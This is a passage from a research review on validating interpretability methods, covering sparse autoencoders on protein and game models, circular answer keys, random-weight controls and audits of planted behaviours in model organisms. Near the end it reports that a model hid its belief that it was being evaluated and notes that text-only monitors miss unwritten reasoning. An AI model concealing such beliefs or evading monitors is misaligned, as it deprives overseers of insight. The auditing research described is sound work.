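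CAFA uses the growth of the answer key as part of its test. Research groups submit predictions, and the organisers wait for new experimental results to accumulate, then score the predictions against them. *On the state of protein function prediction* reports on the fourth round, which compared 148 methods on 46,205 proteins after a five-year wait. *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes the third round, in which experimental screens also supplied new annotations for hundreds of genes. Researchers could test an SAE feature in the same way. They would record the unlabelled proteins on which it fires, then check whether these later gain the label more often than similar proteins on which it does not fire.

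The growth is slow, though. In the 2005 version of the database that Škunca and Dessimoz used, 846 of the 1,093 function terms they studied had too few annotations to train a predictor. By 2013 all 1,093 had enough, but another 6,573 terms that can apply to bacteria and similar organisms did not.

A prediction missing from the answer key may be an error rather than a discovery. *Combining guilt-by-association and guilt-by-profiling to predict Saccharomyces cerevisiae gene function* argues that a high-scoring "false" prediction is best viewed as a novel one, and describes how an expert curator compared 120 of them with the literature. Without that check, any high-scoring error could be counted as a novel prediction. In the circuit-tracing study of Geneformer and scGPT, 98.7% of the predicted gene pairs were absent from the databases. Kendiukhov cautions that this need not mean the pairs are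 new regulatory relationships, because the predictions come from co-expression, and co-expressed pairs rarely appear in curated databases.

### Using a probe to find out what the SAE missed

Even with an incomplete answer key, researchers can test a known concept that has no matching SAE feature by training a probe for it on the same activations. If the probe succeeds, as it did with the chess board, the activations contain the information and the SAE failed to isolate it.

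A probe's success needs two controls. The probe may read the concept from traces of the input left in the activations, so it should do better on the trained network than on one with shuffled weights. It may also have learned to recognise protein families, as the ESM-2 probe for active sites mostly had, so the test proteins should come from different families than the training proteins.

A probe's failure to find a concept is harder to interpret than a success. The network may not encode the concept, or it may encode it in a form the probe cannot read, as when researchers used linear probes to look for black and white discs in Othello-GPT. The probe may also have had too few training labels.

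Missing labels distort a comparison between an SAE feature and a probe less than they distort an absolute score. If a database labels a random 40% of binding sites, the chance that a position has a label is 0.4 times the chance that it is a site. A probe that learns to predict the labels therefore still ranks the positions in the right order. The missing labels make measured precision too low for both the probe and the SAE feature. Against these labels, a perfect detector would have an F1 of 0.57, so the feature that scored 0.51 is close to the best possible result. Comparing it with a good probe would show this, whereas a fixed cut-off of 0.5 makes it look mediocre.

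*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages (viral DNA inserted into a bacterial genome), compares an SAE feature with a neural-network classifier. Both are built on Evo 2, a language model trained on DNA, whose developers had reported the feature as one for prophages. On the benchmark's genomes, the feature fired cleanly on prophages in some cases, but in others it was noisy or fired elsewhere. Its average score was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for the classifier, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Evo 2 therefore seems to contain somewhat more information about prophages than this one feature captures.

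The claim that Geneformer lacks regulatory logic rests partly on retrained SAEs, whose results varied by layer. Known targets stood out for none of the 48 transcription factors in layer 0, 5 in layer 11 and 1 in layer 17. A more direct test would be to train a probe on the knockdown results for some transcription factors and test it on others. The probe would have to beat a second probe that receives only the gene statistics, since these alone predict most of the responses.

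## When the method and the answer key share a source

When an answer key shares a source or an assumption with the method or the model, validation is circular and makes the method look better than it is. Gaps in the key usually have the opposite effect.

### How the overlap arises

Synthetic data have the most obvious overlap, since SynthSAEBench builds activations as the sparse sums of directions that SAEs assume.

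In board games, researchers choose which properties to score and how, and Karvonen and colleagues based these choices partly on earlier interpretability research. They took some of their strategic chess properties from a study of AlphaZero, a chess program. Their rule for reconstructing the board uses only high-precision features, because earlier work suggested that interpretable SAE features tend to have high precision. They also chose a layer where linear probes were accurate. A method that described the network correctly but in a different form could therefore score badly. Karvonen and colleagues warn that another reconstruction rule could give qualitatively different results.

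With planted objectives, the problem is that the training data can leave traces in the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow topic. The activations differed even on the first few tokens of unrelated text, and adding this difference to the model's activations made it write text that resembled the training data. An auditor could therefore identify a planted behaviour from traces of the documents that planted it, but a habit that emerged gradually during ordinary training might leave no such traces. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the traces, so the ordinary conversations in half of AuditBench's transcript data may make that testbed more realistic. Introspection adapters have a related problem, because Shenoy and colleagues both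 trained and tested them on models with planted behaviours.

In biology, curators infer many protein labels from sequence similarity, and ESM-2 learns from the same similarity. Gene databases and single-cell models can share a source too. *A Literature Review of Gene Function Prediction by Modeling Gene Ontology* lists "Inferred from Expression Pattern" among the kinds of evidence that Gene Ontology accepts as experimental, and STRING uses co-expression as one of its sources. Attention in Geneformer, a single-cell model, also reflects co-expression, so a match between it and these databases may only mean that both draw on the same kind of measurement.

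### A precedent from genetics

Geneticists had the same problem with programs that predict whether a missense variant (a mutation that replaces one amino acid with another) is harmful. *The evaluation of tools used to predict the impact of missense variants* (Grimm et al., 2015) tested ten of these programs on five datasets and found two types of circularity.

In type 1, the test set includes variants that the program trained on. Testing on newer variants avoids this. For example, *Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation* tested REVEL, a program whose training data ended in October 2015, on variants that a public database released after that date.

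Type 2 circularity can occur even when no variant appears in both sets. *Beware of circularity* attributes it to the way researchers fill mutation databases, where the variants of a protein usually all have the same label. Suppose a database lists 20 harmful variants of protein A and 20 harmless variants of protein B. A program that labels every variant of A harmful and every variant of B harmless gets all 40 right without learning anything about mutations.

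Researchers can detect type 2 circularity by comparing a program's performance on "pure" genes, whose variants all have the same label, with its performance on "mixed" genes, which have both harmful and harmless variants. *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* reports this comparison using a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. FATHMM, an older program, scored 0.327 on pure genes and 0.183 on mixed ones. VariPred, based on a protein language model, scored 0.466 on the mixed genes. The pure and mixed sets came from different databases, so circularity may not be the only cause of FATHMM's drop.

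Grimm and colleagues found that circularity can make a program appear the most accurate, so it can change the ranking of methods as well as their scores.

Both types have equivalents in protein interpretability. Simon and Zou's random split can put closely related proteins in both halves of the data, which resembles type 1. A feature that recognises an enzyme family but gets credit for finding its active site resembles type 2. The equivalent of a mixed gene is a group of near-identical proteins, only some of which work. Lu and colleagues ran this kind of test using single mutations in enzymes, but they tested RumiFold's answers. Researchers could also run it on individual SAE features.

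### What Swiss-Prot's evidence codes reveal

UniProt attaches codes to many of its annotations to show what evidence supports them. The manual, UniProt (2025), gives the entry for granzyme A, a protein that immune cells use to kill other cells, as an example:

| Annotation | Evidence code | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Peptidase S1 domain, positions 29–259 | ECO:0000255 | A rule that recognises the domain from its sequence |
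| Attached sugar, position 170 | ECO:0000269 | A published experiment on human liver tissue |
| Individual strands and helices | ECO:0007744 | A crystal structure |
| Active site, positions 69, 114 and 212 | None shown | |

Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO Evidence Codes* defines ECO:0000255 as "Inferred from Sequence Model" and has a separate code, ECO:0000250, for similarity to another protein's sequence or structure.

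InterPLM's features matched the peptidase S1 domain, among other concepts. In granzyme A, the label for this domain comes from a sequence rule, so a match there means that two pattern detectors gave the same result for a sequence. That is still a finding about ESM-2, because nobody gave the network the rule, but it is weak evidence that the network represents what the domain does. Simon and Zou's check of a missing peptidase label in InterPro has the same limitation, since InterPro also uses sequence models to identify domains.

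Manually reviewed annotations are not always based on experiments. According to Gene Ontology, its largest source of manually reviewed annotations is a project that infers functions from protein family trees. *Resolving the Ortholog Conjecture* reported in 2012 that experiments supported less than 1% of all Gene Ontology annotations. Copying annotations between related proteins also made their functions look more alike than they were, because a copied label is identical to the original.

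An invented example shows how this can inflate a score. Suppose a family has 100 proteins, of which 80 have a working active site. Experimenters have tested 10 and found that 8 work. A curator then copies the active-site label to the 90 untested proteins. An SAE feature that detects the family fires on all 100:

- According to the database, 98 of the 100 firings are correct, so precision is 0.98.
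- In reality, 80 are correct, so precision is 0.80.
- Among the 10 tested proteins, 8 are correct, so precision is again 0.80.

Restricting the test to experimental labels gives the right answer here because the tested proteins are typical of the family. It also requires records of negative results. Without them, the two proteins that lack a working site would look the same as untested ones.

The main drawback of filtering labels by evidence is a smaller answer key. *How far can you borrow?*, a study of copying annotations between species, restricted its answer key to experimental evidence to avoid circularity. In a test that also restricted the copied annotations this way, only 30 of 111 reference species had enough. A strict filter can also discard good labels. For example, it would remove granzyme A's active-site positions because they have no evidence code in the sample entry.

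Even with experimental labels, a feature or probe can succeed by recognising protein families, so the test proteins should also come from unfamiliar families, where Lu and colleagues' active-site probe did much worse. Simon and Zou have released their SAEs and code, so other researchers could repeat InterPLM's scoring on experimentally labelled proteins from unfamiliar families without training anything new.

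### Training on the labels

Simon and Zou didn't use Swiss-Prot labels to train their SAEs, although they used them to choose which SAEs to keep. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, put the labels into the training itself. They reserved one SAE feature for each of the Gene Ontology terms in their data, left the remaining features free, and minimised

loss = reconstruction error + label error + logic error

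The label error measures how well the reserved features predict a protein's annotations. The logic error penalises violations of known relations between terms, such as one function being a special case of another. The SAE is applied to the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, and a classifier trained on the labels sets the direction of each reserved feature's vector. The reconstruction error can change the vector's length but not its direction.

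Removing this restriction improved reconstruction slightly but made the features much worse at predicting function. The directions that best predict the labels evidently differ from those that best reconstruct the activations. Like a probe, ProtSAE's reserved features therefore show that ESM-2 contains information about these functions, but they don't show that the network uses those directions as its own units.

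The comparison with other methods supports this interpretation:

| Method | Trained on labels? | F-measure | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | No | 0.444 | 0.565 |
| Linear probe on ESM-2 | Yes | 0.537 | 0.751 |
| ProtSAE | Yes | 0.579 | 0.797 |

ProtSAE's scores are close to the probe's and well above the ordinary SAE's. The probe did better on a third measure, the area under the precision–recall curve (0.522 against 0.487). ProtSAE might be useful for steering a protein model towards a chosen function, but agreement with Gene Ontology can't validate it as it can an SAE trained without labels.

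ProtSAE is more careful than InterPLM about the evidence behind its labels. Its training data include only annotations with certain evidence codes, most of them experimental, though two cover author statements and curator inferences. However, one of its tests takes proteins for 15 terms from all of UniProt. As *UniRule* explains, UniProt labels many unreviewed proteins automatically with sequence rules, so this test may reintroduce some of the circularity that the filter removed. The test excludes the training proteins, but the paper does not mention excluding close relatives of those proteins.

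InterPLM has a similar overlap in its written descriptions. Claude received the proteins' Swiss-Prot entries, including each protein's name, family and function, both when describing a feature and when predicting its activation in new proteins. For example, Claude's predictions for a feature described as a Nudix box detector correlate at 0.98 with the real activations, but a high activation is easy to predict if the protein's entry already mentions a Nudix box.

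The median correlation of 0.72 therefore shows that most features follow something in the Swiss-Prot entries, which contain both sequences and annotations. It does not provide an answer key independent of Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou could measure how much the annotations contribute by repeating the test with the sequences alone.

### Networks with random weights

A random-weight control tests whether a score depends on what the network learned. Researchers scramble the network's weights, train new SAEs on its activations and score them in the usual way. (The random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues instead left the network intact and randomised part of the SAE.) The results differ greatly between testbeds:

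| Network | Score | Random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2-8M | Features that match a Swiss-Prot concept, best layer | 0 | 2,548 |
| Chess | Coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Chess | Reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Othello | Coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Othello | Reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 |

When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds of features still each detected a particular amino acid. Matches with domains and binding sites are therefore evidence of learning, but matches with simple properties of the input are not.

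The random Othello network's seemingly high coverage score of 0.27 is about what an SAE feature that never switched off would get. Averaged over a game, about half the squares hold a disc, so a given square is "mine" in roughly a quarter of positions. A feature that always fires has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25 for this property, giving an F1 of 0.40. If the benchmark divides the total for 128 properties by 192, as Cao and colleagues report, the average becomes 0.40 × 128 / 192 = 0.27. The random network's features may therefore carry no information about the board.

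In chess, at most 32 of the 768 properties can be true at once, so a feature that always fires would average no more than 0.08. The random network's 0.11 is slightly above this limit, perhaps because its activations still reflect recent moves. Reconstruction gives a clearer contrast in both games because it excludes low-precision features.

In language models, the control often fails to distinguish trained networks from random ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions with the weights randomised in several ways. They then had another language model describe 100 features from each SAE. To test a description, they gave that model passages with some tokens marked and had it judge whether the feature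 had fired on those tokens.

In the largest Pythia model, descriptions of features from trained and random networks were about equally accurate. The test distinguished the two better in the smallest model. Accuracy fell almost to chance only when the researchers replaced the input with noise, so that the same token looked different each time it appeared. A description can evidently score well even if the network has learned nothing, as long as the network treats each token consistently.

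However, features from the random networks usually fired on only one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, features fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring this range as well as the accuracy of descriptions.

They suggest that board games differ from language because a word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has a clear meaning of its own, whereas an important chess concept need not be rare. Another likely reason is that a single token reveals the word, but the network has to work out where a knight is 20 moves later.

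It would be wrong to conclude from these figures that protein models passed the test and language models failed. The experiments differ in several ways:

- Simon and Zou shuffled trained weights, Karvonen and colleagues started from new random ones, and Heap and colleagues tried several schemes, which gave somewhat different results.
- InterPLM counts only features with an F1 above 0.5, so many weak matches would still produce a count of zero. Coverage averages all the scores and can't hide them in this way.
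- InterPLM does not count amino-acid detectors as matches, whereas the language test gives full credit to a feature that detects a single word.
- Simon and Zou tried 20 SAEs per layer on the trained network and 6 on the shuffled one, although this can hardly explain the difference between 2,548 and 0.

A fairer comparison would use the same kind of randomisation and separate simple input properties from learned concepts in every testbed.

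The control also cannot detect the circularity in Swiss-Prot. Shuffling the weights destroys everything ESM-2 learned about protein families, including whatever it has in common with the curators' sequence rules, so a feature that detects a family and one that detects a working active site would both disappear. The control does not show whether the trained network uses a feature, either.

### Floors and ceilings

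A random network shows how high a score can be without learning, but even a trained network may score well because simple facts about the input give the answer away. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposed in October 2026 that researchers interpret a probe's score using two reference points. The floor is what a chosen set of simple inputs can predict, and the ceiling is what the full input can predict. The probe's result is then

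share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A share of 0 means the probe did no better than the simple inputs, and 1 means it recovered everything the full input could provide.

For Othello, the simple inputs record which player placed each disc but ignore flips. From these, Garg could predict whether squares are black, white or empty with an accuracy of 0.80. The ceiling is 1 because the moves determine the board exactly. A linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations scored 0.74, so

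share recovered = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

An accuracy of 0.74 is above the 0.46 expected by chance but below what ignoring flips would achieve. With "mine" and "theirs" as labels, ignoring flips gives 0.81 and the linear probe scores 0.99. From these rounded figures, the probe closes about 95% of the gap between 0.81 and perfect accuracy, and Garg reports 92%. This is strong evidence that the network keeps track of flips.

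The negative result shows what the linear probe could recover, which may be less than the activations contain. Garg's nonlinear probe recovered 45% for black and white. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes, which had an error of 1.7%, would have recovered about 92% against the same floor.

Garg also applied the method to scGPT. The probe's target was how precisely a gene's activity can be measured from a group of cells. That precision depends on depth, which is how much RNA the laboratory sequenced in each cell, and on how much the gene's activity really varies between cells. The floor is what depth alone predicts. To avoid circularity, Garg estimated the real variation from half the cells and gave scGPT only the other half.

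| Dataset | Score (R²) | Floor | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 human blood cells | 0.81 | 0.60 | 57% |
| 20,000 blood cells from several donors | 0.57 | 0.13 | 52% |

R² is the share of the variation in the target that a probe explains. Judging by raw R², scGPT seems to represent the first dataset much better than the second, but it covers nearly the same fraction of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling in both. The implied ceilings are about 0.97 and 0.98. For the first dataset, the fraction is (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.97 − 0.60) = 0.57. Across four datasets, it ranged from 28% to 57%, so scGPT represents this kind of biological variation only partly.

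The ceiling matters more when the input is less informative. Garg trained small transformers to combine simulated studies whose true effects varied by an unknown amount. On data with more measurement noise, a probe's score for the quantity needed to weight the studies fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling on the less noisy data and 82% on the noisier data, so most of the drop in its score came from the data.

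Garg's results for language models include another example of a shared source. Earlier researchers trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chatbot's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that saw only short word sequences from the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the text contained the answer key. This means the probes' high scores can't show whether the chatbot had formed its own representation of the user.

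For proteins, the accuracy of a sequence search is a natural floor. In Hu and colleagues' enzyme test, BLAST's accuracy was 80.5%. If the ceiling is 1, the classifier that received only the list of active SAE features recovered (0.789 − 0.805) / (1 − 0.805) = −8% of the gap between floor and ceiling. The classifier that also received activation strengths had an accuracy of 85.6% and recovered 26% of the gap. The calculation is rough because the true ceiling is unknown, but it gives a more modest impression than the accuracy alone.

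The result depends on the choice of floor, so Garg recommends choosing it before looking at the probe's scores and reporting several floors when none is clearly right. A weak floor or a ceiling that is too low makes the network look better than it is. The floor and ceiling also need to be reasonably far apart, because when they are close, small errors can change the share a great deal.

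## Whether results carry over to other models, and what each testbed costs

Random-weight controls and well-chosen baselines make a score on one network easier to trust, but they don't show that the method will do equally well on another. Researchers mostly want to use these methods on large language models, so it matters how closely a testbed resembles one. Closer resemblance usually means a more expensive testbed, less complete ground truth, or both.

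### Three senses of realism

A testbed can be realistic in its training, in its size and design, or in the question it is used to answer. A network trained on data is more realistic than one that researchers constructed. A large transformer that reads and writes text is closer to current language models than a small one that predicts chess moves. A test is closer to real use if the goal is to find something an auditor would need to know about a new model.

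| Testbed | Learned from data? | Similar to current language models? | Similar to an auditor's question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic activations | No, there is no network | Only in some statistics | No |
| Programs compiled by Tracr | No | Transformers, but tiny | No |
| InterpBench | Yes, but forced to follow a program | Transformers, but tiny | No |
| Othello and chess | Yes | Transformers, but small | Partly |
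| Proteins and cells | Yes | Some are large, but none of the standard ones use text | Partly |
| Planted objectives | Yes, with the behaviour added on purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Natural behaviours (CHIVE) | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The statistics in the first row include the length of the activations, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched to one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The largest network in TracrBench has 2.7 million weights. Protein models can be as large as some language models, but much of the SAE research on them uses the smallest ESM-2 model.

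"Partly" refers to different shortcomings in different testbeds. Tests on games and proteins mostly measure whether a network represents a concept already on a list, whereas an auditor is looking for something nobody has listed. CHIVE uses real behaviour in real language models, but gives the predictor both the behaviour and a possible cause.

Planted objectives look best in this table. Their weak point is the planting, which may leave traces that a natural habit would not.

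### The same habit planted in different ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters how a behaviour is planted in a model. A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have an unwanted or unnatural behaviour. The team released 61 model organisms in July 2026, based on two language models with about a billion weights each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each has one of three harmless habits: it treats eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favours Italian dishes when discussing food, or mentions submarines when discussing military subjects.

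The researchers planted each habit in seven ways. Six further train a finished model on transcripts, on documents or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Each kind of training has one version that uses only the habit's data and one that adds an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, repeats the DPO stage of OLMo's original training with part of the data changed to favour the habit. This imitates how ordinary training data might happen to encourage a habit in a commercial model.

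Combining three habits, seven methods and two base models gives 42 models. The other 19 come from repeating some of the training with the data in a different order or from a different source.

A habit that appears often is easier to find, whatever the training method. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all versions of a habit appeared about equally often on relevant prompts. In the OLMo models, the cake errors appeared in 23–31% of answers, the Italian dishes in 9–15% and the submarines in 75–81%. The team left out the submarine models trained on documents, because another language model could often guess the habit from their ordinary output. Sheshadri and colleagues did not match their AuditBench models this way, so some of the differences between those models may only reflect how strongly each shows its behaviour.

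Szablewski and colleagues also used the 61 models as teachers. They had a teacher write answers, then trained a fresh copy of the other base model on those answers, a process called distillation. This produced 96 students, including some whose teachers had only been instructed to show the habit.

In one test, an activation oracle answered questions about a model's activations on unrelated prompts, and a language model that did not know the habit tried to name it from those answers:

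| Models | Average success with the activation oracle |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained teachers | 5.6% |

Integrated DPO scored lowest or nearly lowest with both the oracle and steering, for every habit and both base models. With the logit lens, this pattern did not hold for the Italian-food habit. The ranking of the other training methods varied with the habit, the tool and the base model, so no method is reliably the easiest to interpret. SAEs gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

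Adding unrelated data had less effect than earlier work suggested. Across eight comparisons on OLMo with the activation oracle, it lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ordinary conversations in AuditBench's transcript data may therefore add less realism than hoped. The source of the data mattered more. When the researchers regenerated the submarine data with a language model, the habit appeared about as often but was generally harder to read. Changing the order of the data made little difference, but they tested this only on the cake habit, which most tools read poorly anyway.

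Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data have an unnatural style, which makes the resulting models easier to interpret. A student model trained on its teacher's answers does not pick up that style, because the habit appears there in otherwise normal text.

This would explain why distillation makes a habit harder to read, but a harder test isn't necessarily more realistic. The students of DPO-trained teachers still have a planted habit, so their 5.6% does not show that natural habits are equally hard to read. The 10.8% for integrated DPO is more informative about realistic training, but it is an average over only a few small models with harmless habits. All the tools in the main comparison could compare the altered model with the original. They usually did worse without the original, and an auditor of a new commercial model may not have a suitable model to compare it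 with.

The study is still a good reason to distrust tool rankings based on a single kind of planted model. AuditBench partly avoids this problem by training each behaviour in four ways. Its tools' average success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group to 22.2% on the hardest.

### How synthetic data exposed two faulty metrics

Synthetic activations are the least realistic testbed, but they can reveal faults that a more realistic one would hide. Chanin used them in May 2026 to audit six scores from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models. Two of the scores did badly:

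- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with probes for several related classes, such as professions. It removes the SAE features that matter most to one probe and measures how much more this harms that probe than the others.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained on biased data, in which every doctor is a man, for example. It removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

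Chanin built equivalents of these tests on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and applied them to 35 trained SAEs, three deliberately damaged ones and a perfect one made from the true features. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and how well the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. A correlation of 1 means the score put the SAEs in the right order, and 0 means the score was unrelated to how well the directions matched.

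| Score | SAE features removed | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 |

At its usual setting of 10 features, TPP had almost no relation to true quality. The relation was stronger (0.42) for features that the SAEs were too small to contain, where a sound score should show none. SCR looks acceptable at 10 features, but it still ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores.

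Chanin also found problems on a real language model, so in this case the warning from the synthetic data carried over. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. With 500 features removed, both TPP and SCR fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

TPP is also noisy. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. With 50 features removed, the average score was 0.094 and the standard deviation was 0.021. Two single scores have to differ by about 3.93 × 0.021 = 0.083 for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level, and that is nearly as large as the average score.

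Sparse probing, which tests whether a few SAE features are enough to detect a concept, did much better. With 16 SAE features, its scores had a 0.87 correlation with true quality on concepts that combine several true features. It was less useful for single true features, where almost every SAE scored above 0.99 even though their match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On real language models, the most reliable score was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

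However, the synthetic results depend on how the data are built. When Chanin changed the synthetic model in reasonable ways, the correlation for SCR at its usual setting varied from 0.90 to −0.10. On some versions, a researcher would have concluded that SCR works well, so testing on one version is not enough, as with planted habits.

### The same SAE settings on language and protein models

No study appears to rank the same interpretability methods on both biological and language models. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* compares several sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs, but only on protein models. The closest comparison is *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026), which used the same settings to train SAEs on language, vision, protein and genomic models. Almost none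 of the SAE features were dead (meaning they never fire) on GPT-2, compared with 72% on AlphaFold3. On ESM3, a protein model, the share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

The cause is a large constant in some of the activations. Suppose one activation is always about 1,000, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An SAE feature whose starting weight on the constant activation is +0.01 gets +10 from it on every input, so it always fires. A feature with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. Features that never fire receive no gradient, which makes them hard to correct through training.

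Simon and colleagues measure the problem with the ratio

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where μ lists the average of each activation and σ lists their standard deviations. For an SAE with 8,192 features that keeps the 64 largest activations, the share of features that are dead before training is approximately

Φ(2.42 − 4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 2.42 is the level that only the top 64 of 8,192 features exceed, and 4.26 is roughly the largest deviation, in standard deviations, to expect among 100,000 inputs. In AlphaFold3, γ is about 15, so the formula gives Φ(2.14), or 98%. Simon and colleagues observed the same figure. In GPT-2, γ is below 1, which gives at most about 3%. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of dead features of this kind.

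Subtracting the average from the activations before training prevents most dead features. It reduced their initial share from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3. On ESM3, the corrected SAE also found more biological concepts than an uncorrected one with four times as many features. A popular alternative, an extra loss term meant to revive dead features, helped on some models but still left at least 75% of features dead in the worst cases.

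Researchers who compared methods only on GPT-2 would therefore have found little reason to subtract the average, and those who used only AlphaFold3 might have concluded that SAEs don't work. γ varies greatly between the layers of a single model, so this isn't a general difference between biology and language. But measuring γ takes little compute, so researchers can check it before assuming that an SAE result will carry over.

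Sparsity can also differ between SAEs on protein models and those on language models. Setlur and colleagues' SAEs on ESM-2-8M averaged 252 to 727 active features per amino acid, depending on the layer, for only 320 activations. Chanin's SAEs on Gemma-2-2B kept 50 or 100 features active for 2,304 activations. In two of the three protein-model layers, the SAE averaged more active features than there were activations. This makes reconstruction much easier, so good reconstruction there is weak evidence of how well the same design would work on a language model.

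### Which methods each testbed can score

Some methods cannot run on a testbed at all, and others can run on it but have no answer key there.

| Method | Synthetic activations | Compiled programs and InterpBench | Games | Proteins and cells | Planted objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Yes | Poorly, too few features | Yes | Yes, with an incomplete key | Only by whether they help an auditor |
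| Probes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an incomplete key | Only for the known behaviour |
| Circuit-finding | No, there is no circuit | Yes | Only against partly known circuits | No known circuit | No known circuit |
| Steering | No, there is no output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Descriptions in words | No | No | No | No, with a possible exception | Only by whether they help an auditor |

The last row matters most for current work on language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built from two copies of the language model under study, one that describes an activation in words and one that rebuilds the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. The method cannot work with ESM-2 or Othello-GPT, because ESM-2 produces amino acids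 and Othello-GPT produces moves. Activation oracles need a language model too. Gupta and colleagues say InterpBench is unsuitable for testing descriptions in words, and SynthSAEBench cannot test machine-written labels because its features have no meaning to describe.

RumiFold might be an exception among biological models because it answers questions about proteins in text. Researchers could in principle train a natural-language autoencoder on it and compare its descriptions with known binding sites.

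The need for a test is growing. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from mainly seeking a full understanding of the mechanisms in neural networks to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only their text may miss more. Another is that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

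Natural-language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words, revealed cases in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. However, their training rewards a description for helping to reconstruct the activation rather than for being true. The testbeds with the most complete answer keys can't check whether these descriptions are accurate.

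Tests on language models have so far given conflicting results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with a natural-language autoencoder did better than agents without one at investigating a model with a planted problem. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit on natural behaviours. The planted problem may have been unusually easy to read, as the results on model organisms suggest, or the two tests may require different skills.

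### What each testbed costs

The costs are in different units, and few of the papers put a price on human labour.

| Testbed | Main expense | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic activations | Training SAEs | 15–20 minutes per SAE on one H100, a data-centre chip |
| Compiled programs | Writing the programs | 72 of TracrBench's 121 programs written by hand |
| InterpBench | Training networks | Usually 1–8 hours per network on one RTX A6000, a workstation chip |
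| Planted objectives (AuditBench) | Training data and agent runs | 6,000 transcripts or 40,000 documents per behaviour, and 16 runs per model and tool |
| Natural behaviours (CHIVE) | Calls to a language model | $1–2 per investigation |
| Proteins | Training SAEs | 0.5–2 billion amino acids per SAE |

Comparing many SAE designs takes the least compute with synthetic data. At the reported speed, the 35 SAEs in Chanin's audit would take about 9 to 12 hours on one H100. Generating the data takes almost no compute, since one chip produces hundreds of thousands of samples per second.

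Compiled programs require skilled labour because they are written in RASP, which few people have experience with. In 2024, Thurnherr and Scheurer tried to have language models write the programs. An early version of GPT-4 Turbo wrote 49 of the 121 programs correctly, and the researchers wrote the rest. In a later test on 101 of the programs, a newer version was given 20 examples to learn from and five attempts at each program. It succeeded on 57, mostly easy ones, but solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so new programs should now take far less skilled labour.

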